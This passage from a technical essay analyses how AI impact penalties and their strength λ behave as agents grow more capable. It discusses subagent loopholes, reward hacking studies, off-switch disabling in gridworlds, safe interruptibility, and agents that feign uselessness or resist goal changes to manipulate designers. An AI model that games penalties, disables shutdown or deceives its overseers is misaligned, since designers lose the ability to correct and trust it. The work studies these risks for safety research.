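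1. The robot builds a second robot from spare parts. It programs the second robot so that, if the first ever pursued one of its two auxiliary goals, the second would neither help nor hinder it. Neither Q-value changes, so building the second robot incurs no penalty.
2. The first robot switches the second one on and gives up control over it. If it could still give orders, the second robot's abilities would raise its own Q-values and bring back the penalty.
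3. From then on, the first robot takes only the no-op, so its penalty is zero whatever the second robot does.
4. The second robot takes the master key and makes the widgets. If the task reward counts widgets no matter who made them, the first robot collects it.

The first robot's penalty is λ times zero, so no value of λ deters it. A higher λ makes the plan more attractive, because the robot would be penalized for doing the work itself. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could also avoid the penalty by persuading a person to act for it.

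The objection applies to penalties on gaining power. If the first robot had to give up its own arms to build the second, for example, it would lose the ability to achieve its auxiliary goals and be penalized for it. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it is less exposed to the objection. But Naiff and Goel warn that under this measure, a powerful enough agent can still do a lot of damage while keeping its options open.

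Measures that track the world rather than the agent avoid the problem. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world with billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing changes in them no matter which agent causes them.

The objection is theoretical, and the gridworld agents used to test AUP had no way to build another agent, so their results neither support nor refute it. Step 1 is also harder than it sounds because, with many auxiliary rewards, the second robot must leave the first robot's prospects for all of them unchanged. But the plan only has to incur a smaller penalty than doing the work directly, not a penalty of exactly zero, and Naiff and Goel report that the restrictions on the subagent are loose.

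### Which problems λ can solve

Lindner and colleagues' review covers six main challenges for impact penalties. The table's last column shows what a designer can achieve by changing λ.

| Challenge | Example | Effect of changing λ |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction can be dangerous | A car on a highway | A higher λ pulls the agent toward the dangerous action |
| Offsetting | The vase on the belt | A higher λ strengthens the incentive |
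| Small actions have large, unpredictable effects | Movement that alters the weather | λ decides only whether the agent is idle or unrestrained |
| The measure ignores whether a change is good or bad | The chemical plant | No value reliably separates clean production from toxic |
| Effects arrive late | A jump that needs a landing | λ changes the size of the penalty but not the error in it |
| λ itself is hard to choose | A narrow usable range | A schedule may help |

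Only the last challenge is mainly about λ. The third is caused by the measure, although it looks like a problem of strength because the agent does nothing unless λ is small. Suppose that any action at all changes the weather, which adds 9.8 to the impact of both the careful and the reckless plan. The careful plan now beats doing nothing only when λ is below 0.08, and it still beats the reckless plan only when λ is above 0.25, so there is no longer any value of λ at which the agent prefers the careful plan to both alternatives.

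Lindner and colleagues note that this gets worse as agents become better at predicting the consequences of their actions. A possible remedy, which they take from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. The agent would estimate how much its action changes the chance of each kind of weather, given everything else that might affect it. For most actions, the change is close to zero. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that worked this way.

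The fifth challenge is that some measures predict delayed effects by assuming that the agent will do nothing after its next action. An agent considering a jump is therefore penalized as if it would never prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming instead that the agent will continue with its current policy.

### A sweep of penalty strengths in language models

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues varied penalty strength for language models over a much wider range. They built 32 simulated environments from real regulations with known loopholes, leaving out the amendments that later closed them. They then used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write strategies that scored well under each set of rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. A second language model translated each strategy into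 actions and calculated its score. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the training process added a rule against it, so the model had to find another.

The scoring gave points for gains and deducted points for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account. Liu and colleagues multiplied only the deductions by λ, testing values of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 (the original scoring), 5 and 20. They measured recall, the share of the historical amendments that matched a loophole the model had found. Recall was 61% with the original scoring and stayed largely flat across the values tested. Stronger penalties delayed the first success, but the model still found most of the loopholes when λ was 20.

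They also tried four ways of restraining the training process in three of the environments, where recall without any of them averaged 0.70.

| Restraint | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Less random sampling of strategies | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Adjusting how varied the model's output is | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 0.67 |

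The best result, 0.57, is a small improvement. Recall in each environment is a multiple of 0.1, which suggests that each has ten amendments, so the model missed about four more out of 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that these measures narrow or slow the search without changing what the training rewards.

This fits the argument about poor measures. A strategy that obeys every written rule may trigger no deductions, in which case a λ of 20 still produces no penalty. But the experiment was a mild test of penalty strength. The training ranked the strategies in each group by score and based the reward on their rank, so a larger deduction mattered only if it changed the order. A λ of 20 could not overwhelm the rewards for success the way a large λ did in SafeLife. Recall also counts everything the model found during training, rather than measuring how the finished model behaves. The deductions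 were not an impact measure, and λ stayed constant within each run, so the study did not test a schedule.

### Hard limits and strict priority

Designers who distrust λ can forbid any plan whose impact exceeds a limit, or they can rank safety strictly above the task.

With a hard limit, usually written ε, the agent maximizes its task reward among the plans whose measured impact is below that limit. Naiff and Goel argue that this makes some errors in the measure less important. The measure has to be accurate for plans below the limit, but the exact number hardly matters for a plan far above it. If the limit is 1, a disaster is ruled out whether its measured impact is 50 or 500.

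Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes the second approach, with five separate objectives: deference to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. It measures impact with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs. Large gaps between the weights give the safety objectives strict priority, so the task reward affects the choice only between plans that are equally good on safety. That reward has to be bounded, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula.

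Strict priority is closely related to a very strong penalty. If the task reward lies between 0 and 1, then with λ above 100, no gain in reward can justify even 0.01 of extra impact. In the three-plan example, this agent would do nothing. To get useful work from it, the designer has to treat all impacts below some tolerance as equal, which brings back the limit ε.

Lindner and colleagues suggest a third option, in which the agent asks its designer for feedback when its measured impact is high. This would help when a change is large but good, such as capturing carbon dioxide. But the designer still has to decide how high the impact must be before the agent asks.

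None of these alternatives repairs a poor measure. The harmful plan with a measured impact of zero passes every limit, and an agent that puts low impact strictly first would choose it over the careful plan. The designer also still has to choose a number. In the three-plan example, which leaves out the harmful plan, the agent is idle if the impact limit is below 0.2, careful if it is at least 0.2 but below 1.0, and reckless if it is 1.0 or higher. A designer who doesn't know this range could start with a tight limit and loosen it, or start with a loose one and tighten it, as the safety budgets discussed earlier do. Either schedule risks skipping the safe values, just as a schedule for the penalty's strength does.

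## What happens when capability grows faster than the penalty

In the extended three-plan example, the beginner's careful and reckless plans improved equally as it became more skilled, so a rising λ could stay within the usable range. But new abilities may help the reckless plan more. In that case, the λ needed to deter the reckless plan rises, while the λ at which the agent gives up stays the same.

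### The definition of outpacing

Capability outpaces the penalty when the extra reward available per unit of extra impact rises above the current λ. Write r for a plan's reward and i for its impact, with c for the careful plan and u for an unwanted one. Outpacing occurs at training step t if some unwanted plan satisfies

(r_u − r_c) / (i_u − i_c) > λ(t)

The highest value of the left side over all unwanted plans is the lower edge of the usable range, or the required λ.

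In the three-plan example, the reckless plan earns 0.2 more reward than the careful one and has 0.8 more impact. Suppose this extra reward doubles every 100 steps, nothing else about the plans changes, and the designer raises λ according to λ = 0.5 + 0.005t.

| Step | Extra reward of reckless plan | Required λ | Scheduled λ | The agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | careful |
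| 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | careful |
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | careful |
| 300 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | careful and reckless tie |
| 400 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | reckless |
| 500 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 | reckless |

The λ needed to keep the agent careful reaches the scheduled λ at step 300. For the next hundred steps, raising λ above the schedule would still make the agent careful. At step 400 the required λ reaches 4, and above 4 the agent prefers doing nothing to the careful plan, so raising λ no longer works. By step 500, λ would have to be above 8 for the agent to prefer the careful plan to the reckless one, and below 4 for it to prefer the careful plan to doing nothing. No λ meets both conditions, so the agent is reckless when λ is below 7.2 and idle when it is above 7.2.

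Raising λ faster only postpones the problem. If λ rose by 0.01 per step, the agent would be careful until step 350 and idle until about step 434. It would then become reckless, because a quantity that keeps doubling eventually exceeds one that grows linearly.

The example assumes that the careful plan never improves. If the rewards of both plans doubled every 100 steps, the upper edge would always be sixteen times the lower one, and a λ that doubled at the same rate would work indefinitely. The danger therefore depends both on how fast the agent gains new abilities and on whether those abilities favor reckless plans over careful ones.

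### Bounding the task reward

Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the task score have a maximum prevents this kind of outpacing. Let M be the maximum, and suppose that every unwanted plan has at least D more impact than the careful plan. The agent can never gain more than M − r_c by being reckless, so the required λ can never exceed

(M − r_c) / D

With a maximum of 1, this is 0.25, so the schedule's starting λ of 0.5 is always enough. With a maximum of 2, it is 1.5, and the schedule keeps λ above the required level throughout. There is still a usable range of λ for any maximum below 4.

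The careful plan also has to earn close to the maximum. If it earned only 0.1 out of a possible 1, the reckless plan could eventually earn 0.9 more, and the required λ would rise to 1.125. But the agent would give up on the careful plan once λ exceeded 0.5.

A capped reward gives the agent no reason to do better than the maximum, even when it could do so safely. The designer has to replace an open-ended goal, such as making as many widgets as possible, with a quota, such as making a hundred. Setting the quota requires knowing roughly what careful work can achieve. If the quota is too low, the designer loses useful work, and if it is too high, the agent has more to gain from recklessness. Raising the quota each time the agent reaches it gradually removes the protection the cap provides.

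Bounding the reward also doesn't keep D large. If the agent finds a plan that earns the remaining 0.2 with only 0.04 more measured impact, the required λ is 5, which is outside the usable range. This is harmless if the plan's impact really is that small. But the measured impact may be too low, either because the agent's estimate of impact is out of date or because the measure misses some of it.

### Impact estimates that lag behind the agent

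In a complex environment, the agent cannot compute its impact exactly, so it uses a learned estimate. If the estimate stops improving while the agent keeps learning, the penalty still reflects what the agent could do earlier in training.

In their SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues trained the network that estimates auxiliary Q-values only on situations met by a separate policy that pursued the auxiliary reward. They then froze the network while the task agent learned and the penalty strength λ rose. The agent could therefore reach situations that were rare or absent in the network's training data.

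Suppose the factory robot's designer trains such a network before the robot has learned to open locks. The network learns that a master key is useless for every auxiliary goal. If the designer then freezes the network and the robot learns to open locks, taking the key still incurs no penalty at any λ.

A larger λ can help if the estimate captures some of the harm. Suppose the network estimates the reckless plan's impact at 0.3 instead of 1.0. That is only 0.1 more than the careful plan's, so the required λ rises from 0.25 to 2, still below the 4 at which the agent gives up. If the network estimates both impacts at 0.2, no λ can make the agent prefer the careful plan. A larger λ also magnifies errors about harmless actions. If the network overrated the careful plan's impact at 0.5, the agent would give up at a λ of 1.6.

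The SafeLife results suggest that an out-of-date estimate can still be useful. Turner and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, up to a new level in every episode. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, and the researchers suspect this was because the auxiliary reward became noisier and harder to learn. But for every number of levels, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than training without a penalty. They did not compare a frozen network with one that kept learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm the lag caused.

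One remedy is to train the auxiliary network in advance on everything the agent will meet. For the task where new cells appear at random, Turner and colleagues had the agents practice first on easier levels and trained the auxiliary network on both kinds of level. This works only if the designer knows what the agent will meet. They also suggest off-policy learning, in which a network learns from actions that another policy chose, so that the estimate and the agent could improve together. Krakovna and colleagues approximated the values behind the penalty in their gridworlds from the states and transitions encountered, but such an estimate has no information about places the agent hasn't been.

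### Acts that the measure scores too low

Even an up-to-date estimate fails if the impact measure has a gap. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an AI may think of a loophole that its designers cannot. Known loopholes include subagents and offsetting. A larger λ deters the agent from using a loophole only if the measured impact of doing so is still sufficiently higher than that of the careful plan.

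A more capable agent is more likely to find the gap in the impact measure. A measure that worked well for one agent can therefore fail for a more capable successor at the same λ, even though the measure and the available plans are the same.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to track billions of features of the world is partly a response to this problem. The agent has to leave all the features nearly undisturbed, so each added feature should make a loophole harder to find. They concede that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and set the features to any values it wanted. The penalty is supposed to stop it before then. They also point out that the AI calculates the penalty itself, using its own probability estimates. If the designers define the penalty carelessly, the AI might be able to lower it by changing how it processes its inputs.

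### Abrupt changes in behavior

In the worked example, the reckless plan's reward grows smoothly, but the agent's impact stays at 0.2 until step 300, then jumps to 1.0 and remains there. A designer who watched only the impact would have no warning of the jump. The margin between the scheduled and the required λ actually widens for about the first 150 steps.

Research on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward function, suggests that real agents can change this suddenly. The experiments below show how capability can expose a flawed reward, but none of them used an impact measure, so they don't show how an impact penalty performs.

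Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed rewards and evaluated the agents by the true reward each flawed one was meant to represent. The tasks involved traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, but also tried longer training, finer control of actions and better observations.

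In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent received a reward for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway drive faster, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

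As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. The table groups the cases by type of flaw.

| Flaw in the reward | Cases | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting λ too low is a flaw of the first type, while a poor impact measure belongs to one of the others. Only one of the five failures came from wrong weights, which fits the view that designers should fix the measure first. But the researchers built these nine cases, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each flaw is in practice.

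Most of the abrupt changes appeared between separately trained agents with networks of different sizes, so they are better evidence about reusing a λ from one agent to the next than about raising it during a single run. In a Riverraid test of training length, the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, and true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued. Larger networks had not caused this drop with the same flawed reward, so one way of increasing capability can reveal a problem that another does not.

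Greater capability doesn't always lead an agent to the bad plan. In another version of Riverraid, the agent received a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more points, so both rewards rose, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving.

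Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could detect the bad agents without seeing the true reward. Each detector compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent in the same situations and gave the agent a suspicion score. Bad agents received higher scores than good ones 45% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The researchers conclude that extrapolating from trends isn't enough to ensure safety.

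### Predicting when hacking will take over

An abrupt change may still be predictable from earlier training runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained language models to solve programming problems whose grading had a loophole. The prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own easy version. The paper defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploited the loophole.

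Changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem could move the onset substantially, even with the same starting model, so how often the model cheated before training did not determine the onset. More attempts per problem could make it earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the loophole by chance. The onset also varied between runs with identical settings.

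Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator of training. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of attempts, then updates the probabilities based on which attempts earned more reward. The update also accounts for how a successful hack on one problem affects the others. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training setups.

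The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Predicting five real runs of each setup from five others gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator also ranked the setups by onset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67. One setup had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs seldom reached the threshold before training ended. Without it, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%, so the comparison hardly changes.

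The researchers then used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training runs with these orderings, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before then.

A similar simulator for impact penalties might use small trial runs to estimate when the required λ will exceed the scheduled λ. But it would need trial runs in which agents had found the reckless plan. Deng and colleagues knew the loophole in advance, could detect its use, and drew all their problems from the same pool. Their results don't show that a simulator could predict an exploit that no earlier agent had used.

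### Adding penalties as exploits appear

A designer who can't predict an agent's exploits can add penalties as the exploits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested this on language models they trained for clinical counseling and creative writing. The main reward came from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Such networks have quirks an agent can learn to exploit.

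Every five training steps, a second language model read 32 of the agent's recent responses with their scores. It looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor and could add one new penalty to a list. A third model checked every response against the list, and each habit it found lowered the agent's reward by 0.5. A penalty stayed on the list until no sampled response triggered it. The weight of each penalty, also written λ, stayed at 0.5 throughout, so the method changed which habits it penalized but not how strongly.

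Over 200 steps, the method found 20 habits in counseling and 15 in creative writing. Baldo and colleagues compared it with training on the reward model alone, using separate benchmarks to judge quality. The counseling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the writing benchmark from 0 to 100. The late scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Training | Counseling: best | Counseling: late | Writing: best | Writing: late |
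|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. By the end, about 60% of the counseling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs of responses that targeted the habits they had found. A new agent still exploited the corrected model, mostly through different habits. This supports continuing to look for gaps as the agent improves. But the researchers did not test a larger λ or a fixed list of penalties, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from updating the list.

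The method also reacts late, because it can penalize only habits that have already appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose as it did without penalties until the list included a penalty for it. This delay is acceptable for a verbal habit in a draft reply, but when an agent acts in the world, the first use of a new exploit may be the harm the designer wanted to prevent.

### Timetables, measured capability and measured harm

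The worked example also shows what happens under three kinds of schedule when capability outpaces the penalty. Suppose each training step is one episode and the agent always switches immediately to its best plan.

The timetable is again λ = 0.5 + 0.005t.

Suppose the designer of a capability-based schedule measures the required λ every 50 steps and sets λ to 1.5 times that value. The required λ grows by about 41% between measurements, so the 50% margin is just enough.

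For a schedule based on harm, λ starts at 0.25 and follows the feedback update with a limit of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1. Each reckless episode raises λ by 0.08, each idle episode lowers it by 0.02, and careful episodes leave it unchanged.

| λ follows | Steps 0 to 300 | Steps 300 to 400 | After step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | careful | reckless | reckless |
| Measured capability | careful | careful until step 350, then idle | idle |
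| Measured harm | careful, with about 22 reckless episodes | careful, with about 25 reckless episodes | reckless or idle, then always reckless |

A timetable is the easiest to run, and Wainwright and Eckersley used one in SafeLife, as did Turner and colleagues. But small errors in estimating the speed of learning matter a great deal. If the reckless plan's extra reward doubled every 80 steps instead of every 100, the required λ would catch up at about step 211 instead of step 300. The variation that Deng and colleagues found between identical runs suggests that errors of this size are realistic.

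In this example, the capability schedule never permits a reckless episode, and it leaves the agent idle when the usable range closes. But the schedule depends on measuring how much the agent could gain by being reckless. The agent's own task reward doesn't show this, because it stays at 0.8 as long as the agent is careful. The designer has to measure the possible gain another way, perhaps by training a copy without a penalty in a simulator. The copy might miss the best reckless plan, or find the plan with the highest reward and overlook one with a better ratio of extra reward to extra impact. A general measure such as network size could also be misleading, as it would have been in the Riverraid test of training length.

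Under the schedule based on harm, λ rises only after a reckless episode, and about 47 of these occur by step 400. After that, no λ makes the agent careful, and the update makes it alternate between reckless and idle episodes. The λ needed to stop the agent altogether also keeps rising. From about step 585, it rises by more than 0.08 per step, which is faster than the update can raise λ even if every episode is reckless. Overman and Bayati's bound on average harm offers little protection because it depends on a threshold that keeps growing.

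A designer can combine these schedules, for instance by using the timetable as a minimum and letting feedback raise λ further. In the example, this avoids the 22 reckless episodes before step 300, but not the 25 that follow. If the designer also measured capability, they would see the required λ approaching 4 before the range closed, and could stop training, cap the task reward or look for a better careful plan while the agent was still behaving well.

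## How the schedule affects correction and shutdown

Every schedule for λ assumes that the designers can stop the agent and change its reward. Turner and colleagues describe rounds of correction in *Conservative Agency*. For these to work, the agent has to leave intact whatever the corrected task needs and let the designers make the correction. If a robot hides in the factory when the designers come to switch it off, they can't correct it, even if it has broken nothing.

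Most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off earns no more reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of settings, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. An impact penalty therefore has to penalize avoiding shutdown heavily.

### Why gains have to count

Suppose the factory robot has two auxiliary rewards, each with a Q-value of 10 while it is running and 0 once it is off. It predicts that if it does nothing, someone will switch it off, so both Q-values are 0 in the baseline. If the robot hides, both stay at 10.

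Hiding causes no losses here, so a penalty that counts only losses would be zero. AUP counts changes in both directions, so hiding has an unscaled penalty of 20. The same rule stops the robot from switching itself off when nobody else is about to do so, since that would lower both Q-values from 10 to 0. Turner and colleagues want an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it.

### The Correction gridworld

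Turner and colleagues tested this in Correction, a gridworld level where the agent must disable an off-switch to reach its goal. The agent has two steps to disable it, and a yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

The experiment compared seven agents. The AUP variants used λ = 0.67, and relative reachability used λ = 0.2. All agents except the standard agent and model-free AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level.

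| Agent | Leaves the switch alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | yes | compares staying on with being shut down |
| AUP with an inaction baseline | yes | makes the same comparison |
| AUP counting only losses | no | avoiding shutdown causes no loss |
| Relative reachability | no | avoiding shutdown causes no loss |
| Model-free AUP | no | penalty for disabling too small |
| AUP with a starting-state baseline | no | penalty for disabling too small |
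| Standard agent | no | has no penalty |

Only the first agent got the best outcome on all five levels. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would do as well if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline, so they credit these design choices rather than the use of auxiliary goals. The evidence on shutdown comes from one tiny level in which the planning agents knew exactly when the shutdown would come.

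### The off-switch arithmetic

Model-free AUP counts gains and still disables the switch. To explain why, Turner and colleagues consider a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step on which the agent is running. With γ = 0.996, the value used in the experiment, disabling the switch immediately gives a Q-value of

1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250

They put the Q-value of doing nothing for one step at

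0.996 / (1 − 0.996) = 249

The value of waiting is this high because the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The two values differ by 1, and dividing this difference by SCALE gives a penalty of 1/249, or about 0.004. λ would have to be about 249 for this penalty to outweigh a task reward of 1.

But λ has to stay far below 249, because the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ, and when λ is above 1 the agent never finishes the task. It then leaves the switch alone only because it has nothing to gain by staying on. A schedule can move the agent between disabling the switch and doing no work, but it can't make the agent do the task and leave the switch alone.

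Lowering γ makes the penalty larger. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 1/9, so λ would have to be 9, which is still too high. Turner and colleagues also found that low values of γ heavily penalize ordinary movement.

Comparing longer sequences of actions solves the problem. If the agent does nothing for several steps, it is shut down and its Q-value is 0. If it disables the switch and then does nothing, its Q-value is still about 250. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is now about 1. The table compares the two versions, ignoring discounting of the task reward and the small penalties for ordinary moves.

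| λ | Net reward for the goal | Cost of disabling, one-step comparison | Cost of disabling, longer comparison | One-step agent | Longer-comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | disables | disables |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.40 | disables | disables |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.67 | disables | leaves alone |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.90 | disables | leaves alone |
| 1.2 | −0.20 | 0.005 | 1.20 | leaves alone | leaves alone |

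With the longer comparison, the agent accepts shutdown when λ is between 0.5 and 1, and would still do its task on a level without a shutdown. If λ rises steadily from near zero to 0.67, the agent has a reason to disable its off-switch for about the first three-quarters of the rise. A designer who lowers λ from a high value reaches this safe range first, but has to stop before 0.5. Both ends of the range grow with the task reward. If the reward were 2, the range would run from 1 to 2, and the agent would have a reason to disable the switch at the default λ of 0.67.

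The comparison has to cover enough future steps to include the shutdown. Nine steps were more than enough in a gridworld level where shutdown came after two steps, but an operator who reviews an agent's work once a week may switch it off thousands of steps after the action that prompted the shutdown. The agent also needs a model good enough to predict the shutdown, and outside a gridworld its model won't be perfect.

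### Safely interruptible agents

An impact penalty is meant to reduce the agent's reward for resisting correction or shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) instead try to keep the agent from learning anything from its interruptions. They describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside, it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip is therefore 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

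*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, points out that an agent can be biased toward shutdown as well as against it. If shutdown gives a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing shutdown when it expects a positive return from continuing, and by causing shutdown when it expects a negative one. A strong impact penalty with a poor baseline could make the expected return negative and so lead the agent to seek shutdown. In SafeLife, for example, an off-switch that ended the penalties for randomly appearing cells would become more attractive to the agent as λ rose.

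Under Orseau and Armstrong's method, pressing a button temporarily switches the agent to a different policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The interruption doesn't change the agent's rewards or observations. Whether it biases the agent depends on how the agent learns.

- Q-learning updates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. An action that someone forces on it doesn't change that assumption, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible if the agent explores enough.
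- Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including forced ones, so it learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong repair it by using an action that the agent would have chosen for itself.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* leaves open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and gives methods that adjust the policy directly as an example. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists one such method, policy gradient, as not safely interruptible without modification. The SafeLife agents were trained under a rising λ with PPO, which is also a policy gradient method.

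Orseau and Armstrong's method has a schedule of its own. When someone presses the button, the interruption takes effect only with probability θ, which starts below 1 and rises toward it. If every press worked from the start, an agent that people always stopped in one situation might never learn what happens next there. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the same two reasons for this schedule: agents need some uninterrupted experience, but in the end they have to respond to interruptions. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient for Q-learning is

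θ = 1 − c / log t

where t is the training step and c is a constant between 0 and 1.

| Training step | Presses that work, c = 1 | Presses that work, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 97.8% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 98.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 93% | 99.3% |

With c = 1, one press in fourteen still fails after a million steps. As with a weak early penalty, the designer accepts less control at first so that the agent can learn. This is reasonable in a simulator, but an operator who needs to stop a real machine wants every press to work. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster.

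Orseau and Armstrong's result doesn't carry over directly to changes in λ. In *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, Armstrong (2016) calls interruptibility safe policy change and corrigibility safe value change. Changing λ is a value change because it alters what the agent is trying to maximize, whereas an interruption alters what the agent does for a while. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the task reward is correct, but designers who adjust λ are usually still looking for the right reward.

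### Acting before a planned increase

If λ stays constant during each episode and nothing carries over to the next, an agent that has learned only to maximize its reward within one episode gains nothing by preparing for a later change in λ. The SafeLife agents come close to this case because their λ rose by only about 0.000025 over a 1,000-step episode.

If λ changes noticeably within an episode, the agent can gain by timing its impact. Suppose an episode of the factory robot lasts two days, and the robot has an 80% chance of needing the master key on the second day for a job worth 0.3. Taking the key has an impact of 0.4, and λ is 0.5 on the first day.

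| λ on day two | Take the key on day one | Wait until day two | The robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.08 | waits |
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.04 | 0, because the key costs more than the job earns | takes it on day one |

The robot takes a key that it may never need because it knows the impact penalty will increase. If it hadn't known, it would have waited, and on the second day the higher penalty would have led it to leave the key alone.

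The stepwise baseline contributes to this problem because it penalizes each action's effects only once, which is partly why Turner and colleagues chose it. An agent that acts early is therefore penalized only at the early, lower λ. An inaction baseline keeps penalizing an effect for as long as it lasts, including after λ has risen, but brings back the offsetting problem.

A falling λ gives the robot a reason to postpone its impact. This does no harm at first, but the designer can then infer little about the robot's later behavior from its good behavior early in the episode.

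### Agents that plan across updates

A more capable agent might consider how its designers will change it after the current episode. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that such an agent would by default resist changes to its goals. An agent that maximizes some quantity U expects to get less U if its designers make it maximize something else, even if it knows that they meant to give it the other goal all along. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and builds only agents that are also corrigible.

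When the argument is applied to λ, its conclusion depends on how the agent values the future. The agent may judge its future behavior by its present λ, as in Soares and colleagues' argument, or it may care about the reward it will actually receive under whatever λ applies then. These two cases lead to different answers in the three-plan example.

| Change in λ | New plan | Effect per round, judged by the old λ | Effect per round on reward received |
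|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | reckless to careful | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.1 to 5 | reckless to nothing | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 to 0.1 | careful to reckless | −0.60 | +0.30 |
| 5 to 1 | nothing to careful | −0.20 | +0.60 |

Both kinds of agent have a reason to resist an increase in the penalty. The first kind would lose 1.2 over ten rounds from a planned rise from 0.1 to 1, so it would accept a loss of up to 1.2 to prevent the change. Only the first kind resists a decrease. This seems to favor starting with a strong penalty, since the second kind, which cares about the reward it receives, won't resist weakening it.

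However, the agent has a reason to make the designer relax the penalty faster. Suppose a designer starts at λ = 2, keeps the same agent, halves λ after every idle round, and stops halving when useful work appears. Over twenty rounds, an agent that starts work at once earns 0.4 per round, or 8 in total. An agent that pretends to be useless for four rounds gets λ down to 0.125, then follows the reckless plan for sixteen rounds and earns 14. To the designer, the four idle rounds look exactly like the effect of a penalty that is too strong.

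Other schedules give the agent other reasons to deceive. It gains by hiding its skill if λ rises with measured capability, and by hiding harm or influencing whoever reports it if λ rises with measured harm. A fixed timetable gives the agent no measurement to distort, but it adapts poorly to unexpected progress. The agent could still try to influence the people who wrote the timetable.

Calibrated Collective Oversight adjusts λ after each action and chooses each action using only the current λ, so its selection rule doesn't reward steering λ. But the utility scores come from a model, and if those scores reflected an action's effect on later values of λ, the incentive to steer λ would return.

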